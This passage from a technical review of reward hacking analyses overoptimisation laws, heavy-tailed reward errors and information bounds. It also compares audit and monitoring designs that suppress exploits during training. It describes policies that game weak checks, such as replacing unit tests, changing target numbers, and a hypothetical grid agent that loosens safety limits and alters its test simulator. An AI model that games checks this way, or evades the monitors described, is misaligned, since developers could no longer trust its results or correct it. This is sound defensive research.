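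Moving from the best of 1,000 responses to the best of 10,000 raises the KL limit on the gain by only 18 per cent but requires between 10 and 100 times as many labels. If only one response in 100 suits a given prompt, the figures in the third column are 100 times as large and those in the fourth are 10,000 times as large.

The square in the second formula comes from fixing the pairs in advance. A knockout tournament could find the best of *n* responses with *n* − 1 error-free comparisons, but the pairs in each round would depend on the results of the previous one. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive labelling to future research.

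In these formulas, *n* is the number of responses drawn for one prompt from an unchanged policy, not the exploration budget *N*. A training run with 15 million rollouts is not a best-of-15-million search, because the policy changes after every step. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If we directly applied the advice to match *K* to ln *M*, doubling the length of a run would quadruple *K* and raise *M* to its fourth power, from 1,000 labels to a trillion. But reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

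### How well the experiment supports the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged them in pairs, which gave up to 300,000 labels. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they applied best-of-*n* sampling to 128 new prompts, with *n* up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*.

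A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) fitted these peaks closely. It explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of the variation (R²) when the labels had no errors, and 94.7 to 96.3 per cent when random errors changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n sampling with *exponential tilting*, which gives higher-scoring responses more weight instead of choosing only the best.

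The experiment is good evidence that the gain grows very slowly with the number of labels, M. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n sampling, the proposed law, √(ln M), explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80 per cent for √M and 57 per cent for a straight line in M. The evidence for the exact form is weaker. A curve in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent in the same setting and fitted slightly better than the proposed law when the labels contained errors. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. The two forms are hard to distinguish because √(ln M) is almost a straight line in ln M between 600 and 300,000 labels, deviating by at most about 4 per cent of its range.

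The advice on *K* has less support than the law. Aouad and colleagues found the best *n* for each proxy using the gold rewards, which a developer would not have. The close fit supports the formula for the height of the peak, but a developer would still need to know where the peak is. The experiment also included no reinforcement learning or human labels.

### Exploits that the labels miss

In the theoretical model, the proxy gives every unlabelled response an average score. A neural network has no such rule, and may give its highest score to an exploit unlike anything in its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low error on its training data and still lead to a policy much worse than the best one, and that many realistic sets of training data cannot rule this out. This is a worst-case result, and neural networks often do better.

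A simple count gives an idea of how many labels a rare exploit would require. Suppose an exploit occurs in a share *p* of the starting policy's responses, and the proxy scores it above every honest response. Best-of-n sampling then returns the exploit with a probability of about *np*, as long as this is small. To keep exploits below a share ε of the answers it returns, *p* must be below ε/n. By the rule of three, finding no exploit in 3n/ε random responses would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. Since each label covers two responses, the developer needs

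M = 1.5 · n/ε

With a limit of 1 per cent, that is 150,000 labels for the best of 1,000 responses and 1.5 million for the best of 10,000. The number again grows in proportion to *n*, but this result does not require the rewards to follow a normal distribution. It is about 800 times the lowest estimate from the law of Aouad and colleagues, which concerns the average reward rather than the worst errors. The count assumes that the labelled responses are random draws from the starting policy and that the people comparing them recognise the exploit.

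The advice to set *K* near ln *M* also has a simple interpretation. A policy with a KL budget of *K* can switch completely to a behaviour that originally occurred at a rate of e^(−*K*). If *K* equals ln *M*, that rate is one in *M*, so the 2*M* labelled responses contain two examples on average and have an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one.

But a policy can still use a rarer exploit some of the time. With 300,000 labels, the budget is 12.6. An exploit that starts at a rate of one in ten million could then appear in 81 per cent of the policy's responses, although there is only a 6 per cent chance that the 600,000 labelled responses contain an example. A much lower budget would prevent this but would also limit useful learning. The LeetCode exploit, which grew from 0.09 to 79 per cent of responses, needed a KL divergence of at least 5.0, slightly less than that of best-of-1,000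 sampling.

Instead of setting a fixed budget, developers often lower the reward by a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Errors with heavy tails

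The harm a policy can do within a small KL budget depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and examines whether the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function as *t* grows. Financial returns have a heavy tail, while human height has a light one, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average.

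Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their true reward need not be any higher than that of the starting policy. To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold *t* and raise the probability of rewards above *t* to b/t, for some fixed *b*. The average reward rises by at least about *b*. The KL divergence is roughly

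(b/t) · ln( (b/t) / P(t) )

where P(t) is the original probability of a reward above *t*.

Under a heavy tail such as P(t) = 1/t³, the original policy produces rewards above 1,000 once in a billion responses. If the new policy produces them 1 per cent of the time, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If the threshold is a million instead of 1,000, the same gain requires a KL divergence of 0.0003. Under a light tail such as P(t) = e^(−t), it requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

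The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training reaches one depends on how it proceeds. In the example, a run of 15 million rollouts would probably contain no reward above 1,000 unless the policy changed first. The theorem is more relevant when training explores more or when the policy can plan its exploits.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They used one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Most of the score distributions looked normal, with light tails, and one was ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was extremely improbable. Using it in 1 per cent of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02, with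 a KL divergence of 13.35.

This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the samples are too small to settle the question. By the rule of three, 16,000 responses without an extreme score are compatible with a rate of up to one in 5,333. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher scores.

A weak check with a fixed maximum reward, such as the unit tests in the LeetCode environment, cannot produce heavy-tailed rewards. The cap prevents huge errors at a low KL divergence, but a policy can still gain reward by using an exploit more often.

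Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weaker KL penalties lead to ever higher true reward if both the true reward and the error have light tails, the two are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. Suppose the proxy makes errors only on responses of middling quality. If those errors vary more than the true reward does, the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence of this general kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

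The law of Aouad and colleagues also depends on the shape of the distribution. Its square root comes from the normal distribution, and they leave other distributions to future work. In four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were skewed towards low values, so they were not normal. However, these rewards come from a gold model, and the tail that matters for exploits is the tail of the proxy's error.

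### Bits needed for a safe objective

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that can optimise its objective completely, and ask how much information about the designer's wishes the objective must contain for the result to be safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator that tests its code.

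In their model, the designer provides information about the true reward before the agent acts, and the agent then finds the policy that maximises the resulting proxy. The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let *a* be the highest attainability of any single outcome, τ the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and *v* a reference value slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. The number of bits in the proxy about the true reward must then be at least

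(1/a) · [ τ log₂(τ/v) + (1 − τ) log₂((1 − τ)/(1 − v)) ]

The bracket reflects the information needed to find a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a arises because any given safe outcome may be impossible, so the designer has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach one of them.

If τ is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, for example, the bracket is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy then needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million labels, 13 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Marklund and colleagues imagine far larger totals, in which specifying one outcome takes terabytes and the designer needs millions or billions of them. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily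 rare. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits.

The two theories disagree about what happens when optimisation goes too far. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unlabelled response is, on average, as good as one from the starting policy, so in their model excessive optimisation does no harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting point is much better than a typical outcome a powerful agent could bring about, so an agent that pursues the wrong objective loses what was already good. Which assumption fits better depends on the system. A wrong answer to a programming exercise leaves the world much as it was, but an agent controlling an energy grid can make things far worse.

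The theorem's other assumptions also differ from present training. In the theorem, the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent cannot learn from one outcome how good another would be. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. The agent also knows its environment and optimises without limit, while real training stops early and often penalises KL divergence. The researchers leave open how the result applies to a model whose parameters are fixed after training.

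They also prove that, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will together improve on the starting point, as long as some of the best uninformed policies would do better than others. The proof does not show how to find that amount. The limit on bits applies only when the designer fixes the objective in advance. A developer who audits rollouts during training and corrects the weak check can add information about the outcomes the policy reaches, without describing all the others.

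The theorem also concerns much greater harm than most reward hacking causes. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers measure harm on a scale that runs from the value of the world if nobody deploys the agent down to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase leaves the world just below the top of this scale, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built. An empty test function in a training exercise would cause almost no harm on this scale.

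### Rare states and finite samples

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of communication. He studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they approximately agree on the value of a set of objectives. In one type of procedure, called a sampling-tree protocol, agents learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. For any such protocol, there is a case in which the agents must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange their first message, where ν measures how far apart two agents' beliefs are.

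As with random audits, a small sample will usually miss a rare state, even if it is the only one on which the two agents disagree. Nayebi then considers a task with *D* possible states and sets ν to roughly e^(−D), so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with *D*. A task with 20 states would need on the order of 485 million samples. However, this growth comes from the choice of ν. If the *D* states were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/D, and about *D* samples would be enough to expect one example of any given state.

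Nayebi concludes from this result that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that random samples can miss rare, high-stakes states. It includes no policy that learns from a reward, so it cannot establish that training would find those states or that exploits would spread. It also guarantees only that a difficult case exists, and many real tasks may be easier. As with audits that aim to limit the exploit rate, the result does not depend on the size of the training run.

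The theorem covers only agents that cannot choose which samples they draw, so it does not apply to an auditor who can choose what to examine. Nayebi recommends that auditors use this freedom to search the parts of a task where errors would do the most damage, with deliberate attacks as one method, instead of trying to cover every state equally.

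## Choosing which rollouts to audit and how to penalise exploits

The simplest way to audit during training is to choose rollouts at random and give every caught exploit the same lower reward. Whether exploits still get more reward on average than rollouts without exploits then depends on what fraction of them the auditors read.

### The audited fraction at which an exploit stops paying

Let *a* be the reward for passing the weak check, *b* the reward for an ordinary failure, and *c* the reward an exploit receives once auditors catch it. Since every exploit passes the weak check, let *f* now be the share of passing rollouts that auditors read, which is also the chance that they read any given exploit. On average, an exploit then earns

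(1 − f)a + fc

If all the other responses in the group fail, each of them earns *b*. The exploit's average advantage turns negative when its average reward falls below *b*:

(1 − f)a + fc < b

f > (a − b)/(a − c)

This threshold is an original calculation, and it is only approximate when the training software also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

If a caught exploit receives the same reward as a failure, *c* equals *b* and the threshold is 1, so even auditing every passing rollout would only cancel the push towards the exploit. Li and colleagues used a harsher penalty. In the LeetCode environment, where a response can replace its own tests, *a* is 3.5, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is −2.5, so the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5. In Countdown-Code, where the policy can change the target number, the values are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, and the threshold is again 0.5. Their audit budgets covered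 only 33 per cent of passing rollouts in LeetCode and 28 per cent in Countdown-Code. Both are below the threshold, so by this calculation random audits should not have been enough in groups where every honest attempt fails.

A lower audit rate is enough to discourage exploits on easier problems, because correct answers raise the group's average reward. If a share *s* of the honest responses in a group is correct, the threshold falls to (1 − s)(a − b)/(a − c). When a third of passing rollouts are audited at random, training discourages exploits only where more than about a third of the honest responses are correct. It still reinforces them on harder problems, where a rewarded exploit has the largest advantage.

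### The reflected penalty

The penalty that Li and colleagues chose is

c = 2b − a

The reflected penalty is as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. It is called *reflected* because it reverses the sign of every advantage in some groups. Take a group of 16 responses with four exploits and twelve failures. Without an audit, each exploit has an advantage of +1.68 and each failure −0.56. If auditors read all four exploits and the software gives each the reflected penalty of −2.5, each exploit has an advantage of −1.68 and each failure +0.56. If the software instead gives each exploit the failure reward of 0.5, all 16 responses have the same reward and every advantage is zero.

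A zero advantage stops this group from reinforcing the exploit, but it doesn't offset the reinforcement from unaudited groups. Li and colleagues compared rewards for caught exploits in LeetCode. At every step, they audited the eight groups with the fewest passes. In the last ten of 40 steps, 46.37 per cent of rollouts were exploits when the reward was 0.5, compared with 0.04 per cent when it was −2.5.

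Auditing every passing rollout with a strong check did not fully make up for the weaker penalty. In three runs audited this way, the reward of 0.5 left between 1.37 and 21.09 per cent of late rollouts as exploits, while the reflected penalty left none. The weaker penalty also left between 1.8 and 43 per cent of responses replacing the test function, compared with at most 0.12 per cent under the reflected penalty. These figures include correct responses, and rewarding those helps the behaviour persist.

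The penalty's sign seems to matter more than its exact size. When the software divides advantages by the standard deviation, any *c* below *b* reverses the advantages of a group whose passes are all exploits. In one LeetCode run, a reward of −0.25 worked as well.

### Why groups with few passes come first

Li and colleagues set the budget as a fraction of the rollouts that pass the weak check, and spend it as follows:

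1. Sort the groups in the current batch by their number of passing responses, with ties in random order.
2. Starting with the fewest passes, audit every passing response in each group for as long as the whole group fits in the budget.
3. When a group no longer fits, audit it with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes.

For example, suppose a batch has 90 passing responses and a budget of 30 audits. If the smallest groups have 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 passes, checking all of them uses 27 audits. If the next group has 10 passes, auditors read all of it with probability 3/10, so they use 30 audits on average.

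The order follows from the advantages. In a group whose *k* passes are all exploits, the reflected penalty turns each advantage from +A into −A, so an audit of the group changes the total push on exploits by 2kA. It takes *k* audits, so each one is worth 2A. An exploit's advantage is largest when few other responses pass, and so is the value of an audit. For groups of 16:

| Passing responses, all exploits | Change in total push from auditing the group | Change per audit |
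|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Auditing a group with eight exploits achieves about twice as much as auditing a group with one, but uses eight times as many audits.

Li and colleagues prove that their order gives the lowest total push on exploits among designs that audit whole groups, select them only by the number of passes, and use a fixed penalty. The proof requires that the value of an audit does not increase with the number of passes in the group. In the simple case above, this holds if passes in low-pass groups are at least as likely to be exploits as passes in other groups. On 72 sets of real responses, each scored in two ways, the order was the best of these designs in 123 of 144 cases and very close to the best in the rest.

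The condition can fail once an exploit has spread. In the LeetCode runs with a reward of 0.5 for caught exploits, the share of exploits that occurred in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 per cent. The eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more exploits than eight random groups, so auditing them first no longer helped.

### Results in the LeetCode environment

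Li and colleagues started every LeetCode run from the same model, taken from step 80 of an unaudited run, when 24.2 per cent of rollouts were exploits. They trained it for another 40 steps of 256 rollouts each. All the partial audits below had a budget of 33 per cent of passing rollouts and used the reflected penalty. The ranges come from three runs with different random seeds.

| Rollouts audited | Exploits in steps 31–40 | Audits used |
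|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53.40% | 0 |
| Single passing rollouts at random | 45.62–55.78% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36.33–51.68% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.00–0.16% | 1,314–1,385 |
| All passing rollouts | 0.00% | all |

Both kinds of random audit failed, as expected from the threshold of 0.5. Low-pass audits followed the same budget rule, but they covered every passing response in some groups and none in the others. In the audited groups *f* was 1, above the threshold, and exploits gained least in the groups left out.

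In the first five steps, between 55 and 63 per cent of low-pass audits found an exploit, compared with 44 to 46 per cent of audits in random groups. This difference is modest, so much of the benefit must come from where the exploits were found. Low-pass auditing also needed fewer audits over the whole run, because the audit budget shrank as exploits disappeared and fewer rollouts passed the weak check.

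The result also held on 119 held-out problems. After random-group audits, between 49.1 and 62.2 per cent of responses were exploits, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 per cent after low-pass audits. The share of correct responses did not differ detectably, so stopping the exploits did not make the model better at programming, at least within 40 steps.

Low-pass audits also failed with a budget of 10 per cent of passing rollouts, leaving over 40 per cent of late rollouts as exploits in both runs. With 20 per cent, they succeeded in both. The two budgets led to almost the same number of audits, because the larger one removed most exploits early and left little to audit afterwards. One of the failed runs used 801 audits, and the successful ones used about 840 each. Delay was similarly harmful in a single run that started from step 120 instead of step 80, where a budget of 20 per cent left 31.25 per cent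 of late rollouts as exploits.

The number of errors removed is an equally poor guide when developers repair the weak check itself. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on how learning from one prompt affects others, compares two repairs that removed equally many errors and reports that the trained models' true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points, over ten seeds.

A developer can partly predict whether a given budget will be enough. Li and colleagues calculated the total push on exploits from about 1,000 prompts at the start of each run. Its sign predicted whether exploits would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they recorded the prediction in advance. The size of the push was less useful than its sign, and they did not compare their forecast with a simpler one. A more complex selection rule, which audited parts of groups to make the push more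 negative, worked less well in actual training than low-pass audits.

### Why a heavier penalty cannot replace audits

By the threshold formula, a developer who can afford few audits only needs a heavier penalty. Solving it for *c* gives

c < a − (a − b)/f

With the LeetCode rewards, a caught exploit would have to receive a reward below −26.5 if one in ten passing rollouts is audited, and below −296.5 if one in 100 is audited.

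Economists know this trade-off from the study of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, applies economic analysis to law enforcement. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019) summarises the argument that both crime and fighting it impose costs on society. A government should therefore set the punishment and the probability of conviction together to minimise the total loss. If potential offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the probability of punishment times its severity, halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves the deterrent unchanged. When heavier fines are cheaper than more police, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

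The trade breaks down when the training software divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, because a huge penalty also makes the standard deviation huge. To see the limit, write e_i for the distance of response *i*'s reward from the mean of its group of *K* responses, and σ for the standard deviation. The distances add up to zero, so e_i equals minus the sum of the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most K − 1 times the sum of their squares:

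e_i² ≤ (K − 1) · [ (K − 1)σ² − e_i² ]

Rearranging gives

|e_i|/σ ≤ (K − 1)/√K

In a group of 16, every advantage lies between −3.75 and +3.75. An unaudited exploit that is the only pass in its group gets the maximum, +3.75. If auditors catch it and set its reward anywhere below that of a failure, it gets −3.75. The exploit's average advantage is therefore negative only if auditors read more than half of such cases, however large the penalty.

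Li and colleagues call this effect *saturation*. The next table shows it for the group with four exploits and twelve failures when auditors catch only one exploit. The figures are original calculations.

| Reward for the caught exploit | Its advantage | Advantage of each uncaught exploit | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | +1.68 | +6.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.47 | +2.02 | +5.6 |
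| −2.5 | −2.25 | +1.75 | +3.0 |
| −11.5 | −3.50 | +0.95 | −0.7 |
| −100 | −3.75 | +0.34 | −2.7 |
| No lower limit | −3.75 | +0.25 | −3.0 |

A heavier penalty helps here, partly because it shrinks the advantages of the uncaught exploits. But the benefit levels off, and the uncaught exploits always keep a positive advantage. Even with an unlimited penalty, random audits of single rollouts would have to cover about 23 per cent of passing rollouts to make the average total for this group negative. Auditing all four exploits makes the total −6.7, as long as a caught exploit gets a lower reward than a failure.

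The LeetCode experiments agree with this limit. With a reward of −11.5 for caught exploits, the plain threshold is 0.2. Li and colleagues used this penalty and audited random whole groups with a probability of 0.4, which should have been more than enough, but exploits persisted in both runs. Auditing single rollouts with the same probability suppressed exploits in one run but left a late exploit rate of 13.7 per cent in the other. When they combined the same penalty with low-pass audits and a budget of 10 per cent, the exploit rate fell to 2.0 per cent around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2 per cent by the end. When they continued the run, it reached 44.9 per cent within ten steps.

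Developers can avoid saturation by adjusting the advantages after the division instead of the rewards before it. In one run with a budget of 10 per cent, Li and colleagues multiplied the change that each audit made to its group's advantages by 3.1. This reduced the late exploit rate to 0.04 per cent with 456 audits, which covered 4.5 per cent of all rollouts. Harsher penalties can therefore partly make up for less frequent detection, but only if normalisation doesn't cancel the added severity. Many training programs also cap the size of each update, which would again limit very large corrections.

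In Becker's setting, potential offenders know about the punishment and can decide against the crime before anyone is caught. With or without normalisation, a penalty in reinforcement learning can't deter exploits this way, because a policy changes only through rollouts that training has already scored. Even a severe penalty therefore has no effect until auditors catch their first exploit.

### Imitating a full audit with a few

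Statisticians have a standard way to make a small random sample stand in for a complete count, which is to give each sampled item more weight. In *inverse-propensity weighting*, auditors read each passing rollout with probability *f*, and a caught exploit receives

a + (c − a)/f

On average, an exploit then earns (1 − f)a + f·[a + (c − a)/f], which equals *c*, the same reward it would earn if auditors read every rollout. In Countdown-Code, with a target of −0.8 and a budget of 28 per cent, a caught exploit receives −5.94.

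If each advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean, the average update is also the same as in a full audit, because the mean is linear in the rewards. Li and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the average update depends only on each exploit's chance of being audited and the size of its penalty. Auditing whole groups instead of single rollouts changes the noise in the update but not its average. The result no longer holds if advantages are divided by the standard deviation. In one Countdown-Code run with this division, saturation left 19.06 per cent of late rollouts as exploits, compared with 0.82 per cent without the division.

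Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, correct the advantages directly. As Li and colleagues describe the method, auditors read a whole group with probability *q*. If they skip it, its advantages stay as they were. If they read it, the new advantages are

A_weak + (A_full − A_weak)/q

where A_weak is the advantage from the weak check and A_full the advantage after a full audit of the group. The average over both cases is exactly A_full, and it makes no difference whether the software has already divided by the standard deviation.

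Li and colleagues compared these methods with low-pass audits in Countdown-Code. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 40 steps, again starting when about a quarter of rollouts were exploits, and then tested it on 1,000 new problems. The results for the first random seed were:

| Design | Exploits in steps 31–40 | Audits used | Accuracy on new problems, compared with low-pass audits |
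|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
| Whole groups in random order | 50.12% | 2,368 | −5.3 points |
| Inverse-propensity weighting, no division | 0.82% | 1,341 | −6.1 points |
| Group correction, equal probabilities | 2.19% | 1,429 | −8.0 points |
| Group correction, more audits for groups with few passes | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 points |
| Full audit | 0.12% | 5,089 | +2.1 points |

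Over three seeds, final accuracy was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower with inverse-propensity weighting than with low-pass audits, and 8.0 to 11.5 points lower with the equal-probability group correction. The full audit stayed within about two points of low-pass audits. Since the group correction has the same average update as the full audit, its lower accuracy must come from noise. In a given step, most groups receive no correction, and the rest receive one that is several times too large. Low-pass audits are biased, because they leave most high-pass groups uncorrected, but they add little noise.

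Giving more audits to low-pass groups recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the 1,498 audits in the table exclude those used to choose the audit probabilities. To choose them, Li and colleagues ran the strong check on all 5,250 passing responses in a separate set of 1,000 groups. With those included, the design needed more audits than the full audit did. In LeetCode, the group correction with equal probabilities did about as well as low-pass audits, but exploits barely affect accuracy there, so a difference between the two methods could easily go unnoticed.

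Sakib and colleagues do the opposite and audit groups with more passes more often. They wanted an accurate estimate of the training signal that a full test suite would give, and they worked with a fixed set of attempts by coding agents rather than training a policy. They probably chose this order because a group with more passes has more verdicts that an audit could overturn. With plain advantages and groups of 16, four exploits change a group's advantages about 3.2 times as much as one does, measured by the sum of squares, so skipping such groups makes the estimate noisier.

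Li and colleagues, by contrast, use each audit where an uncaught exploit would gain most and leave the unaudited groups as they are, without trying to estimate the full signal. But this difference in aims does not fully explain the difference in order. When they chose audit probabilities to reduce noise in Countdown-Code, low-pass groups still received higher probabilities. The best choice for an accurate estimate also depends on which groups contain the exploits and how many audits each group takes.

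Better selection could save even more audits. In another Countdown-Code run, Li and colleagues gave the selection rule the true verdicts in advance, so it could skip groups where an audit would change nothing. It matched the results of low-pass audits with 648 audits instead of 1,403. Developers don't have the true verdicts in advance, but a monitor that predicts them might achieve part of the saving.

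### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues, who proved that weak verdicts alone cannot guarantee fewer exploits without a loss of correct answers, use audits to supply the missing information. Their method leaves the rewards unchanged and adds a separate correction to each update. Let *g* and *p* again be the shares of responses that are correct and that are exploits, and let *v* be the direction in parameter space that raises the pass rate g + p fastest. Ordinary training moves along *v*. The correction takes three steps:

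1. From the exploits that auditors catch, estimate *h*, the direction that makes exploits more common fastest. Moving against *h* makes exploits rarer, but it may also make correct answers rarer, because both depend on the same parameters.
2. Remove from *h* the part that lies along *v*:

   h⊥ = h − ( (h · v)/‖v‖² ) v

3. Add −λh⊥ to the update, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The correction is perpendicular to *v*, so for a small step it does not change the pass rate. Since the pass rate is g + p, any share that the correction takes from exploits goes to correct answers. Exploits become rarer overall if the correction outweighs the push from the weak check:

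λ‖h⊥‖² > h · v

Moya and colleagues tested this on their digit-replacement task, where 2.2 per cent of responses had been correct after training without audits. With the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct when auditors read every passing response, and 95.2 per cent when they read a random quarter of them.

The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy can produce. With partial coverage, auditors can estimate only h_A, the direction for the exploits they have caught, and the correction changes the share of all exploits at a rate of −λ(h⊥ · h_A⊥). The correction therefore reduces that share only if h⊥ and h_A⊥ point roughly the same way. For example, penalising replaced test functions might also discourage responses that edit the test file, but it could have no effect on programs that fail on one unusual input, or even make them more common.

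Random audits can estimate the full direction without bias if each caught exploit counts 1/*f* times. Each catch therefore counts four times when auditors read a quarter of the passing responses, but 10,000 times when they read one in 10,000, and at that rate nearly all updates contain no catch. Moya and colleagues warn that with this much noise, an individual correction may fail to oppose exploits. Their experiment avoided the problem because about 30 per cent of the model's initial training examples were exploits, so auditing even a quarter of the responses found plenty.

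The method did much worse when Li and colleagues tried it in Countdown-Code. The original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimiser. Exploits then rose to 64.80 per cent of late rollouts, compared with 15.20 per cent without the projection in step 2. The weak check still rewarded every exploit in these runs, and the correction did not outweigh that reward. This is one run of an adapted method, to which the original proofs do not apply, but it suggests that a guarantee for small, exact steps may not hold in an ordinary training program.

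### Audits while an exploit is still rare

Li and colleagues show that selective audits can remove a common exploit from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters within 40 steps. They did not test larger models or check whether exploits return in longer training. More importantly for rare exploits, their experiments began when about a quarter of rollouts were already exploits, so they did not test early detection.

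Low-pass audits in LeetCode covered about 13 per cent of all rollouts, which would be 1.3 million audits in a run of ten million rollouts. This is realistic if the strong check is a program, as it was in both environments, but not if a person has to read each audited rollout.

Even so, the low-pass order could make a small number of audits much more useful for finding a new exploit. Suppose a run of ten million rollouts consists of 625,000 groups of 16, and 5 per cent of the groups, or 31,250, contain exactly one pass. If auditors spread 1,000 audits evenly over those groups, they read one in 31. They would catch an exploit that appears as the only pass in its group at its 31st occurrence on average, compared with its 10,000th under random audits of all rollouts. They would also have an over 99.9 per cent chance of catching it within its first 234 rewards, the lowest number after which Lyu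 and colleagues saw an exploit take hold.

This calculation is original, and no experiment has tested it. It assumes that the exploit appears where honest attempts fail, and auditors would never see one that appears only alongside correct answers. Human auditors may also be most likely to mistake wrong answers for correct ones on hard problems. A developer would still need some random audits, because finding no exploits in low-pass groups is weak evidence about the exploit rate elsewhere, and the rule of three applies only to random samples.

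## Automated monitors between the policy and human reviewers

Auditors who start with groups with few passes look where an uncaught exploit would gain most, but they still do not know which rollouts contain one. A *monitor*, usually a language model instructed to look for suspicious behaviour, can read every rollout and flag some for human review. Reviewers then use the checking budget on flagged rollouts instead of random ones. How much this helps depends on how many exploits the monitor flags and how often it raises a false alarm.

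### The gain over random review

Let *s* now be the sensitivity of the monitor, the share of exploits it flags, and let φ be its *false-positive rate*, the share of all other rollouts it flags. In a run of *N* rollouts with exploit rate *p*, the flags consist of *Nps* exploits and N(1 − p)φ false alarms. If reviewers pick a flag at random, the chance that it is an exploit is

ps / ( ps + (1 − p)φ )

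A random rollout is an exploit with probability *p*. Dividing the chance for a flag by the chance for a random rollout gives the gain, which is the number of random audits that one flag is worth:

gain = s / ( ps + (1 − p)φ )

When exploits are much rarer than false alarms, this is close to s/φ.

In the run of ten million rollouts, where one rollout in a million contains an exploit, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent flags on average nine of the ten exploits and about 10,000 harmless rollouts. Reviewers who read 1,000 of these flagged rollouts find 0.9 exploits on average, compared with 0.001 in 1,000 random rollouts. Their chance of finding at least one rises from 0.1 per cent to about 59 per cent. Without the monitor, they would have to read 900,000 rollouts to do as well.

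| False-positive rate | False alarms in 10 million rollouts | Gain over random review | Exploits found by reading 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 18 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8,900 | 8.9 |

All four rows use a sensitivity of 0.9. Raising it to 1 would add only 11 per cent to the number of exploits found, whereas each tenfold cut in false alarms multiplies that number by about ten.

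The gain is smaller for common exploits. If one rollout in ten is an exploit, the monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent improves on random review by a factor of 9.9. Nearly every flagged rollout is then an exploit, but random audits would also find one quickly.

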